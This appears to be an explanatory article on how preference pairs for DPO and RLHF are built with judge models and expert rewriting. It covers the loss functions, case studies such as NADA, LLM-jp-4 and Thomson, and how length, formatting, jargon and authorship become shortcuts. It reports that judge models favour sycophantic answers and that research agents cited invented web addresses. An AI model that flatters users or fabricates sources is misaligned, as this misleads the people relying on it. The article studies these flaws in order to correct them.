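# Building Preference Data with Judge Models and Expert Rewriting, and the Style and Quality Shortcuts It Can Teach

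## What a preference pair is and what training takes from it

Developers use preference data to teach a language model which of two answers to the same prompt is better. This preference training comes after the model has learned to predict text from an enormous corpus and has been trained to reproduce example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response labeled "better" and a rejected response labeled "worse".

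Comparisons are easier to collect than scores out of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that a rater may hesitate between 7.3 and 8.1 for one answer and still be sure which of two answers is more accurate. But a preference label records only which answer won, not why. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a rater may favour an answer because its length makes it look helpful, or because it sounds confident even though it is wrong. If the winning answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, friendlier or written by a better writer, a model can learn length, friendliness or authorship instead of the behaviour its developers wanted, and the training metrics will still look fine.

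People made the first comparisons of this kind. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) traces the method from robotics through text summarisation to OpenAI's InstructGPT, and then to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which replaced part of the human labelling with feedback from a model applying written principles. In the large synthetic datasets that followed, models write the answers and often supply the labels.

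### One pair, four possible lessons

Here is an invented pair. The prompt asks how many moons Mars has.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Happy to help! Mars has two moons: • Phobos, the larger and closer one • Deimos, the smaller and more distant one" | "Just one, Phobos." |
| Length | 20 words | 3 words |
| Layout | Bulleted list | Plain sentence |
| Tone | Warm | Curt |
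| Number of moons | Two (right) | One (wrong) |

An astronomy teacher who marked the first answer as better would probably have chosen it for the number. But a model could also get this pair right by preferring the answer that is longer, uses bullet points or opens with a pleasantry. All four rules pick the same winner, so we can't tell from this pair alone which one a model would learn from the label.

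Suppose that in a second pair, a long, chatty, bulleted answer that lists three moons for Mars loses to a plain "Two, Phobos and Deimos." The rules about length, layout and tone would all predict the wrong winner, and only the rule about the number of moons would fit both pairs. How often a dataset contains pairs like this depends on how its makers built it.

### From prompts to a trained model

The usual pipeline has six steps: collect prompts, generate candidate answers, score them, have experts rewrite some of them, pair and filter the results, and train. Some projects skip steps or reorder them, but the one that produced NADA, an Arabic–English dataset, came close to the full sequence. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven domain experts spent about a year building the dataset to align a model with Islamic ethical, theological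 and legal traditions.

The experts wrote prompts and compared the answers of three models side by side: a commercial frontier model and two that the team hosted itself, including the one it meant to train. They marked each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable, and kept a prompt only if at least one answer was unacceptable. The team did not intend NADA's prompts to be a representative sample of what users ask.

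Candidate answers can come from one model or from many. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset relied mainly on a single 52-billion-parameter model, while UltraFeedback, a widely used synthetic dataset, samples four of 17 models for each prompt (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *More is Less*).

Someone then has to decide which answers are better. NADA's experts did this themselves, but many projects use a judge model, which is a language model that developers prompt to score answers or pick the better of two. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), recruiting people to compare long answers is expensive and difficult, and a judge model is much easier to set up. The same study found that judge models' preferences differed substantially from people's, in some cases because the judges responded to superficial features such as length.

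In expert rewriting, a domain expert edits a model's answer or writes a new one to serve as the chosen response when none of the candidates is good enough. NADA's experts did both, and sometimes adapted material from outside sources. Their process used a judge model only at this stage. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rated the curated answers for general qualities such as clarity and completeness, and team leads rechecked those with low ratings.

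A preference pair consists of a better answer and a worse one. NADA's 2,243 prompts yielded 5,386 pairs because most prompts had one accepted answer and two or three rejected ones. Filtering can remove many pairs. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, three judge models compared 8,093 candidate pairs and all agreed on 4,846 of them, or 59.9%. The training set is a random sample of 2,400 of those pairs.

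Before training, Sencar and colleagues mixed their examples into a much larger existing collection, bringing the total to about 195,000 preference pairs. They then ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT), followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on the pairs.

### The arithmetic of a comparison

DPO and the older method that it simplifies both start from a formula of 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. The formula assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score, its reward, and that the gap between two rewards fixes the chance that one answer beats the other:

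$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\succ$ means "beats", and $e$ is the constant 2.718…. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. The answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance if it leads by one point and a 95% chance if it leads by three.

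The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the pairs to train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a single number for quality. Training drives down this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected response is $y_l$ (for "loser"). The subscript $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all pairs in the dataset, and $\log$ for the natural logarithm. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score increases relative to the rejected one's. In a second stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

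Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate scorer. The second stage of the older method has an exact best solution on paper: take the starting model's probability for each answer and scale it up or down according to the answer's reward. Rafailov and colleagues ran this relation backwards. If a reward determines a best model, then a model also determines a reward, which they call implicit. Leaving aside a term that depends only on the prompt, it is

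$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same thing for a frozen reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The developer picks $\beta$, a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. An answer has a high implicit reward if the model has become more likely to write it than the reference was. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and the prompt-only term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the DPO loss:

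$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

When training starts, the two models are identical, so for the Mars pair both ratios are 1, the difference is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chosen response later becomes $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely as under the reference, and the rejected response $e^3$ (about 20) times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$. The formula then gives the chosen response a 62% chance of winning, and the loss on this pair drops to 0.47.

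Developers can use the same pairs to train a separate reward model or, with DPO, to train the language model directly. DPO is simpler and takes less computation because it works from a fixed set of pairs and does not need to sample new answers during training. But Oprea and Bâra note that developers can reuse a reward model to rank or filter answers and can audit it independently of the language model. DPO produces no separate reward model to inspect, so anything the language model learns from the pairs by accident goes directly into its writing. In theory, both methods lead to the same best model if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. If it does not, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the methods may produce very different models.

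### The label leaves out the reason

Both losses depend on the two answers only through the difference between their rewards. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged, so a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones can produce the same loss. The loss also doesn't depend on which parts of the answers create the difference. A language model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and DPO uses only the total. In the Mars pair, the greeting, the bullet marks and the word "two" all go into one sum.

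A person who prefers an answer may be weighing correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together. Oprea and Bâra stress that the model gets a single signal about which answer won, with no breakdown of those criteria. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note that one comparison carries at most one bit of information. In their robotics example, someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys, and in every comparison the big box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model can reach zero training error by using colour alone, and may then favour a small red box over a large blue one.

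*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by a list of core features, which the preference depends on, and spurious features, which merely accompany it. In its simplified model, the reward difference is the sum of a core part and a spurious part, and training can lower the loss through either part wherever that part helps predict the winner.

The reason for a preference is hard to recover afterwards. Oprea and Bâra trained ten models to predict the winners in HH-RLHF from the text, and all of them scored below 0.74 ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers also supplied each answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal, the best model reached 0.84. This improvement does not establish why people chose as they did. Length could help prediction because labellers like long answers,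 or because good answers to those prompts need more words.

### Style shortcuts, quality shortcuts and source confounds

A style shortcut is a surface feature, such as length or lists, that predicts which answer won and that the model learns in place of substance. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) name politeness, formatting and agreement with the user as other common candidates. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) found an emoji shortcut in a dataset where the chosen response always came from Gemma 2 9B and the rejected response always came from Mistral 7B, a weaker model. The Gemma answers contained more emojis, and after DPO the difference appeared in the trained models' output.

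A quality shortcut is a gap in general competence, such as fluency or relevance, that predicts the label and that the model learns in place of the specific behaviour wanted. Wang and colleagues mention a dataset from Intel, orca_dpo_pairs, that uses GPT-4's answers as the chosen responses and those of LLaMA-13B, a far weaker model, as the rejected ones. This gap is not a defect for a developer who wants a better all-round assistant, since general competence is what the model is meant to learn. But if the developer used such pairs to teach one habit, such as admitting doubt, the model could fit the labels just as well by learning to write like the stronger model, and a drop in the loss would be poor evidence that it had learned the habit.

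A dataset has a source confound when its chosen and rejected responses come from different authors or models, so that authorship alone predicts the label. Authors differ in many habits at once, so one source confound can introduce many style and quality shortcuts. In NADA, experts wrote the chosen response in 4,899 of the 5,386 pairs (91.0%), and models wrote the rejected ones. A classifier that could only tell expert prose from model prose would get at least nine pairs in ten right. In practice the two are harder to tell apart, because some of the "expert" answers are lightly edited model text and a language model tidied the grammar and formatting of the final versions. A source confound can also be partial. In the grammar-correction dataset, GPT-4o wrote 62.5% of the chosen responses and 40.4% of the rejected ones, so knowing the author improves a guess about which response was chosen but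 doesn't guarantee it is right.

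## Where the chosen and rejected answers come from

The simplest way to avoid a source confound is to take both answers from the same model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so developers can give it the same prompt four times and get four different answers. They can then score the answers and use the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. Authorship then can't predict the label, but many other features of the answers still can.

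### The best and worst of one model's answers

In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) used this method for a family of open Japanese language models. They built separate datasets for an 8-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model, using each model's own answers after SFT. Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy responses.

For each prompt, the team sampled four answers and had a judge model, OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120b, score them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The judge's instructions listed usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. Safety prompts had their own scale, from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. If several answers tied for the lowest score, the team could keep two of them and make two pairs from one prompt.

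The team then kept a helpfulness pair only if the judge scored the better answer above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the other. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other in tokens. These filters left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one.

Length, layout and tone still vary from one sample to the next, and picking the extremes magnifies any feature that tends to rise with the score. Here is an invented case. The answers to a prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and the judge's scores have a mild correlation of 0.3 with length. If both follow bell curves, the average difference in length between the top-scoring and bottom-scoring answer is

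$$0.3 \times 100 \times d_n$$

where $d_n$ is the average distance between the highest and lowest of $n$ scores, measured in standard deviations. For two samples $d_n$ is 1.13, so the winner is about 34 tokens longer. For four samples it is 2.06, which makes 62 tokens, and for twenty it is 3.73, or 112 tokens. The judge's fondness for length is the same in all three cases. A bigger batch just has more extreme winners and losers.

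The 1.5 limit removes the largest length gaps but doesn't balance how often the chosen response is the longer one. If the chosen response were 1.4 times as long as the rejected one in every pair, the whole dataset would pass the filter and length alone would predict every label. The filter also targets the length of the final answers, while the DPO loss covers the entire response, including the reasoning these models write first. The chosen and rejected responses could therefore still differ in the length of their reasoning.

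The judge, gpt-oss-120b, also wrote most of the answers that the models imitated during SFT, so an answer may rank first partly because it sounds most like gpt-oss-120b. The team's licensing rules limited the alternatives by excluding OpenAI's proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama from any part in building the data.

One model's answers may also be too similar to supply many pairs. Liu and colleagues got 5,000 pairs from one set of mathematics prompts for the smaller model at its low reasoning setting, but 874 at its high setting. This is probably because all four answers were good more often with more reasoning, so few prompts had a wide enough margin.

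Some developers require much wider margins between the chosen and rejected answers. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report*, generated 20 candidate recordings per prompt for a speech model. People rated the recordings on a five-point scale for correctness, prosody and naturalness, and the team kept only pairs whose ratings differed by more than 3. If the ratings were whole numbers from 1 to 5, every pair had one recording rated 5 and one rated 1. For a second dataset, a judge model scored recordings from 1 to 10, and the team kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 8. If those scores were also whole numbers, every pair had a 10 and a 1.

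Yan and colleagues present wide score margins between chosen and rejected recordings as their core innovation, and pairs with such margins should contain few labelling mistakes. But a recording that scores 1 may well fail all three criteria at once. If the developer cares about only one of them, such as whether the voice sounds sad when it should, a reward model could fit the labels by detecting bad recordings in general. That would be a quality shortcut, even though the same model made both recordings.

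### A pool of different models

If one model makes the same mistake in all of its answers, even the best answer is wrong. Developers can get more variety from a pool of models, such as the 17 used for UltraFeedback. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), UltraFeedback's developers picked four models at random for each prompt, collected 255,864 answers, and had GPT-4 score each answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers can average the four scores and pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.

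*E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) notes that the pool combined commercial and open-source models. These models differ so much in ability that they won't win equally often. Four of the 17 models answer each prompt, so each model answers about 24% of the prompts. If one model were strong enough to win every time it took part, it would write nearly a quarter of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones. If it also tended to end with an offer of further help, that offer would become a good predictor of a chosen response.

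Another drawback of a fixed pool is that the model in training may have written none of the answers, in which case it gets no feedback on its own mistakes. Thomson Reuters partly addressed both problems in its recipe for Thomson, a family of models for legal, tax and journalistic work. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of preference data. For one kind, each model in a pool of open models writes one answer per prompt. A judge model then compares the answers two at a time, using subject-specific criteria and, as a reference, the source dataset's original answer. The answer with the most wins becomes the chosen response.

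The team excludes every model in the judge's own family from the pool, in case the judge favours their answers. This doesn't remove biases that judges from all families might share, such as a preference for long answers.

For the rejected response, Chen and colleagues use either the second-best answer or, if the model being trained ranked third or lower, that model's answer. The second-best answer is usually decent, so general competence does less to distinguish it from the chosen one, but the difference between the two may be small or a matter of the judge's taste. Using the model's own (on-policy) answer gives it feedback on something it would write. However, this rule selects that answer only when it ranks below at least two others, so the model's own style is always on the rejected side of these pairs.

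For another part of the data, the team generated questions from expert-written documents and let the judge consult the document when comparing answers, so that it could catch answers that sound strong but contain a subtle error. Some candidates came from other models and some from the model being trained. For a third group, the model being trained wrote its reasoning step by step while a critic that could see the document gave it hints. Chen and colleagues value the variety of styles this mix brings. It could also introduce a partial source confound, because answers written with hints have an advantage and will probably win more often.

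### A stronger model's answer against a weaker one's

Thomson's later training data include pairs whose answers were never compared by a judge. Chen and colleagues wanted to improve the model as a research agent, a system that plans an investigation, searches for sources and writes a report. They recorded research runs, went back to particular decisions and had several models continue from each one.

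The team had no reliable automatic measure of quality for planning and searching, so when both models' continuations were valid, they used the stronger model's as the chosen response and the weaker model's as the rejected one. The stronger model was the one that did consistently better on the team's own research evaluation. Because the label depends on a model's overall record, it will be wrong whenever the weaker model happens to make the better plan.

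A shared starting point rules out differences in topic and in earlier steps, but two models will still word and arrange a plan differently. Chen and colleagues' claim that the completions "differ only in the decision being supervised" therefore seems too strong. Since the same rule labels every such pair, a model trained on these pairs could learn the stronger model's phrasing along with its planning, or instead of it.

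The team used a different method for summarising documents and writing the final report, where it could measure factual accuracy. A judge checked each claim against the sources, and the team paired the most accurate version with the least accurate, dropping pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10. No model was the most accurate every time. In the summarising data, every model appears among both the chosen and rejected answers, so knowing which model wrote an answer is a much weaker clue to whether it was chosen. The median difference in scores was also small, at 0.14.

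*Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a set of over 200,000 preference pairs covering general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following. The Jais team started with public preference collections and rewrote their prompts. To get more pairs, it had the Jais model in training answer the rewritten prompts, then had a stronger frontier model criticise each answer and supply a preferred response to pair with it.

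In these extra pairs, the frontier model both critiques the original answer and writes the winning one. Its answer is assumed to be better, so authorship predicts the label every time. This is a more serious problem when less of the original answer survives. If the frontier model only fixes one wrong date, the two responses are almost identical apart from the date. If it rewrites the whole answer, the correction comes with new phrasing, a new layout and probably a different length.

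A good reason to accept that risk is that a stronger model can supply answers that the model in training could not produce. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses affects DPO results more than the quality of the rejected ones, which favours spending money on good chosen responses.

### Answers that are bad on purpose

Developers can also get both answers from one model by asking it for a good answer and a poor one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, used this method because small models were poor judges. When they had Mistral-7B rate answers to about 60,000 prompts, it gave more than 80% of them a 4 out of 5, so the scores gave little basis for choosing between answers.

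To get the chosen response, Xu and colleagues asked for a "top-notch response" that merits 10 out of 10. To get the rejected response, they asked for one that merits a lower score. Each training pair contained the original prompt and the two answers, without these instructions. They trained in several rounds and gave 3, 5 and 9 as example settings for the lower score. They reasoned that obvious contrasts help early on, while later rounds need rejected answers nearly as good as the chosen ones.

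They also offer a proof that the first answer will tend to be better. It assumes that the score $r$ attached to an answer clusters around the answer's true quality $f(x,y)$:

$$p(r \mid x,y) \propto \exp\big(-\gamma\,|f(x,y)-r|^2\big)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", and a larger $\gamma$ means tighter clustering. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each answer when the instruction asks for score $r$:

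$$\pi(y \mid x,r) \propto \exp\big(-\gamma\,|f(x,y)-r|^2\big)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The model starts from its usual distribution over answers and shifts towards those whose true quality is close to the requested score, so a request for a 10 gets better answers than a request for a 3. The algebra is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that when the model is asked for a "3 out of 10" answer, it writes one that users would consider low quality.

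A model might instead give a short, vague or slangy answer. Training on the pairs would then teach it to avoid its own exaggerated version of a bad answer, while the mistakes it makes when its answers are meant to be helpful could go uncorrected. Xu and colleagues report a 34.5% win rate, corrected for length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of answer quality. So the pairs taught something more useful than length alone, although an overall win rate doesn't show which differences between the answers were responsible.

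Corrupting a good answer gives the developer more control. In the Mars example, an editor could change "two moons" to "three moons" and leave the greeting and bullet points unchanged, so the two answers would have almost the same length, tone and layout. But the new count would contradict the answer's list of two moons, and a model could learn to spot that contradiction without learning anything about Mars. Planted errors may also differ from those the model makes by itself, because editors tend to choose errors that are easy to plant.

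Chen and colleagues produced wrong answers without editing anything. They had a language model turn a legal document into a network of facts, issues and rules. In each prompt, they give some facts and an issue and ask which rules matter most. The chosen response lists the rules that the network links to that issue and those facts, and the rejected response lists other rules from the same document. The rejected list is wrong unless the language model made a mistake in building the network.

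One of their examples asks whether prosecutors can claim qualified immunity for alleged investigative acts. The rejected response lists rules about the liability of a municipality and of district attorneys in their official capacity, which are related to the topic but don't answer the question. Both responses draw their rules from the same court opinion, so neither has an obvious advantage in tone or fluency. But the chosen response contains three rules and the rejected response contains two. If this pattern held throughout the dataset, a model could do well by preferring longer lists.

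The team also used a simple program to select naturally occurring failures. Research agents sometimes answered from memory even though they had search tools, and a typical answer cited seven invented web addresses. At points where a search was the right next step, the program marked answers written without any tool as rejected and responses that called a search tool as chosen. In one published example, the rejected response is polished news prose with links and the chosen response is three search queries.

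These two responses look very different, but here the visible difference is the behaviour the team wanted. The model may learn the rule too broadly, though, because the program never creates a pair in which a direct answer is preferred to a search. These pairs therefore don't teach the model to stop searching when it already has what it needs.

### A reference answer against the model's own

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) doesn't use a judge. It takes a reference answer from the SFT data as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Xu and colleagues object that this assumes the model's answer is always worse, which may not be true. The assumption also becomes less reliable as training succeeds, because the model's answers are still marked as rejected even when they are as good as the references.

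If people wrote the references, the pairs also have NADA's source confound, since the chosen answers are human-written and the rejected ones are machine-written.

The table lists the main constructions and the accidental difference that each is most likely to introduce.

| Construction | Intended difference | Likely accidental difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of several answers from one model | Quality, as scored | Length, layout or tone that tends to rise with the score; general competence if the margin is very wide |
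| Best and worst answers from a pool of models | Quality, over a wider range | Habits of the models that win most often |
| Stronger model's answer against a weaker model's | A skill that the stronger model has | The two models' wording, layout, length and fluency |
| Frontier model's replacement against the trained model's answer | Correction of a fault | The frontier model's manner, especially if it rewrites the whole answer |
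| Answers to a "write well" and a "write badly" prompt | General quality | The model's caricature of a bad answer, such as brevity or vagueness |
| Good answer against a corrupted copy | One planted error | Contradictions and other traces of the edit |
| Right items against wrong items from the same document | Relevance to the question | Number of items listed |
| Tool call against an answer from memory | Searching before answering | None separate from the behaviour, but a habit of searching when there is no need |
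| Person's answer against a model's | Human knowledge or judgement | Human prose against machine prose |

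## How judge models score answers, and what they reward too much

Most of these methods use a judge model at some step. The wording of the judge's instructions and the number of answers it is given at once affect which pairs end up in the dataset.

### Scores, choices and tied verdicts

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, list three formats for judge models. A pointwise judge scores one answer, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks several.

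Pointwise scoring takes one judge run per answer and gives a score margin between answers. Four answers take four runs, while comparing every pair takes six, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders. But a scale can be too coarse to separate the answers, as it was for Mistral-7B in *Just Say What You Want*. Two answers that both earn a 4 may look quite different side by side.

Pairwise judges suffer from position bias, which means they favour the answer in a certain position, such as first. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) converted every verdict to a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and averaged over both orders. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first both times with equal confidence, the average is 0.5, which is fair because its choices depended on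 position alone. The second run doubles the cost, and Zhou and colleagues skipped it for GPT-5.1 in one experiment to stay within budget.

Swapping does nothing about other biases. A judge that likes bullet points will like them in either position.

Many prompts also let the judge declare a tie. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) told their judges to do so if two responses were equally good or equally bad. The two training losses described earlier need a winner, so a developer who uses them has to drop the tied pairs or make the judge choose. Forcing a choice is risky because, if two answers are equally good, the judge must be choosing on something other than quality.

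### Rubrics, reference answers and panels

A rubric lists the qualities a judge should look for. The judge in *LLM-jp-4* weighed six qualities, from usefulness to specificity, but returned a single score, so readers can't tell from an 8 which of the six earned it.

Asking a judge to rate a single trait doesn't always stop it from rewarding other qualities. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, studied a judge meant to rate how well a response suited a particular user. They told the language model Qwen-3.5-27B to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. The judge rated the result 1.78, against 0.81 for an ordinary response. Since the model had nothing to tailor its response to, Spohn and colleagues conclude that such judges confuse personalisation with general quality. Using a judge like this to build preference pairs for one trait can create a quality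 shortcut, because the pairs may reflect good writing instead.

To address this, Spohn and colleagues ask about one stylistic property at a time, such as how elaborate a response is, on a scale where neither end is better. A developer who wants a model to express uncertainty could similarly ask the judge whether an answer does so, instead of how honest it is.

Developers can also show the judge a reference answer. This helps when the question has one right answer that the judge might otherwise get wrong, but it can backfire when many different answers would be good. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* reports an extreme case with ERRANT, an automatic metric that counts how many of a system's grammar corrections match a reference. ERRANT's scores for a group of systems had a correlation of 0.39 with people's scores, but the correlation fell to −0.58 when the test also included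 fluent rewrites. A judge model can recognise paraphrases, which ERRANT can't, but if it relies too heavily on the reference it will still mark down good answers that differ from it, though less severely.

Several judge models can also vote on each pair. The same grammar-correction study compared the verdicts of GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 with human preferences. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched people most often, on 80.5% of pairs. A majority vote of the three matched people on 79.0%, presumably because the two weaker judges could outvote the best one. When all three agreed, they matched people on 83.1% of pairs.

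Keeping only the pairs on which all the judges agree works partly by discarding hard cases. Four people examined 50 pairs on which the judges had agreed and 50 on which they had split. At least three of the four picked the same winner in 31 of the unanimous pairs (62%) and 19 of the split ones (38%). The judges chose the same winner as the human majority in 24 of those 31 unanimous pairs. In the other seven, all the judges preferred the answer that the majority had rejected, even though they came from three different companies.

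### Pairs that differ in one feature

If a judge tends to choose longer answers, it may be rewarding length itself, or longer answers may be better on average. To separate these explanations, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features using counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature.

| Feature | What the altered version has more of | Questions |
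|---|---|---|
| Length | Words | 100 from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots |
| Structure | Lists and similar formatting | The same 100 |
| Jargon | Technical terms | The same 100 |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user | 100 generated questions that express an opinion |
| Vagueness | Broad claims in place of specific ones | 78 human-written and 22 generated questions about language-technology research |

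The pairs come from a method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). GPT-4o answers the question, then rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer. It then rewrites that version to remove the feature. The test compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer.

The second rewrite helps control for unintended changes made during rewriting. While adding length, GPT-4o may also fix a clumsy sentence or use a favourite word, and a judge may prefer the longer version for that reason. Comparing it with the original answer, which already lacks the added feature, would not control for these changes. After two rewrites, both versions contain such changes, so most of their effect should cancel.

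The pairs don't isolate each feature perfectly. In the team's example for length, the short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol. Some of these are new facts, and a judge could reasonably prefer the long version for them. The published prompt for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if the team used that prompt, both versions in the structure pairs may have kept their lists.

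Bharadwaj and colleagues then computed two numbers for each feature. For pair $i$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the model's score for the version with more of the feature minus its score for the other version. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the human raters preferred the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of pairs.

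$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0]$$

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the version with the feature. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree. The ideal skew is however often people prefer that version, which need not be 50% because they may have good reasons to like the feature.

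Skew alone can mislead. Suppose people prefer the longer version only in the first two of four pairs, and a model prefers it only in the last two. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair, so miscalibration is 100%. A coin toss would produce a miscalibration of about 50%, whatever people preferred.

### Where models and people disagreed

The team tested four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. It also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge models, all of which have since been superseded. For each feature, three people compared the versions in each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

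Models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the verbose version in 60.1%. The reward models were nevertheless least miscalibrated on structure, at roughly 15%, because people liked structured answers about as much as the models did. People chose the verbose version only 33.7% of the time, so the models' preference for verbosity, though weaker, was further from human preferences.

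The reward models also favored jargon more than people did. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, they disagreed with it in 39.4% of cases.

The judge models chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. The judges' preference for flattery matters for synthetic datasets because models like them supply the labels. Their preferences on length and vagueness also differed widely from people's.

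However, the human majorities are an unreliable standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored each pair 1 if all three people agreed and two-thirds if only two did, leaving out ties and three-way splits. The average for length was 71.9%, so people were unanimous on only about 16% of those pairs. Three people picking between two answers at random would be unanimous on 25%, although the option of voting for a tie lowers that figure. Part of the measured conflict over length is therefore probably noise in the human votes. Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 85.7%, but the researchers labelled those pairs themselves and knew what they were testing. All the questions were in English, with no follow-up turns.

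### An imbalance in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from Skywork. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model can therefore lower its training loss a little by favouring either feature.

The team also measured how strongly each feature correlated with being preferred in the counterfactual pairs, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average over the five features was −0.12 for people's choices, a slight preference against the features, and +0.36 for the reward models', a clear preference for them. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but that comparison ignores the signs of the two numbers.

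The researchers suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because the team did not train a second set of reward models from scratch on balanced data. The three judge models also shared several of these preferences, and nothing suggests that they learned them from Skywork.

The team tested whether new data could change what the existing reward models score highly. For most features, it selected Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response and left the chosen response unchanged. This method is called counterfactual data augmentation. The team fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, adding some ordinary pairs for the structure and jargon features. The table gives the changes in percentage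 points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
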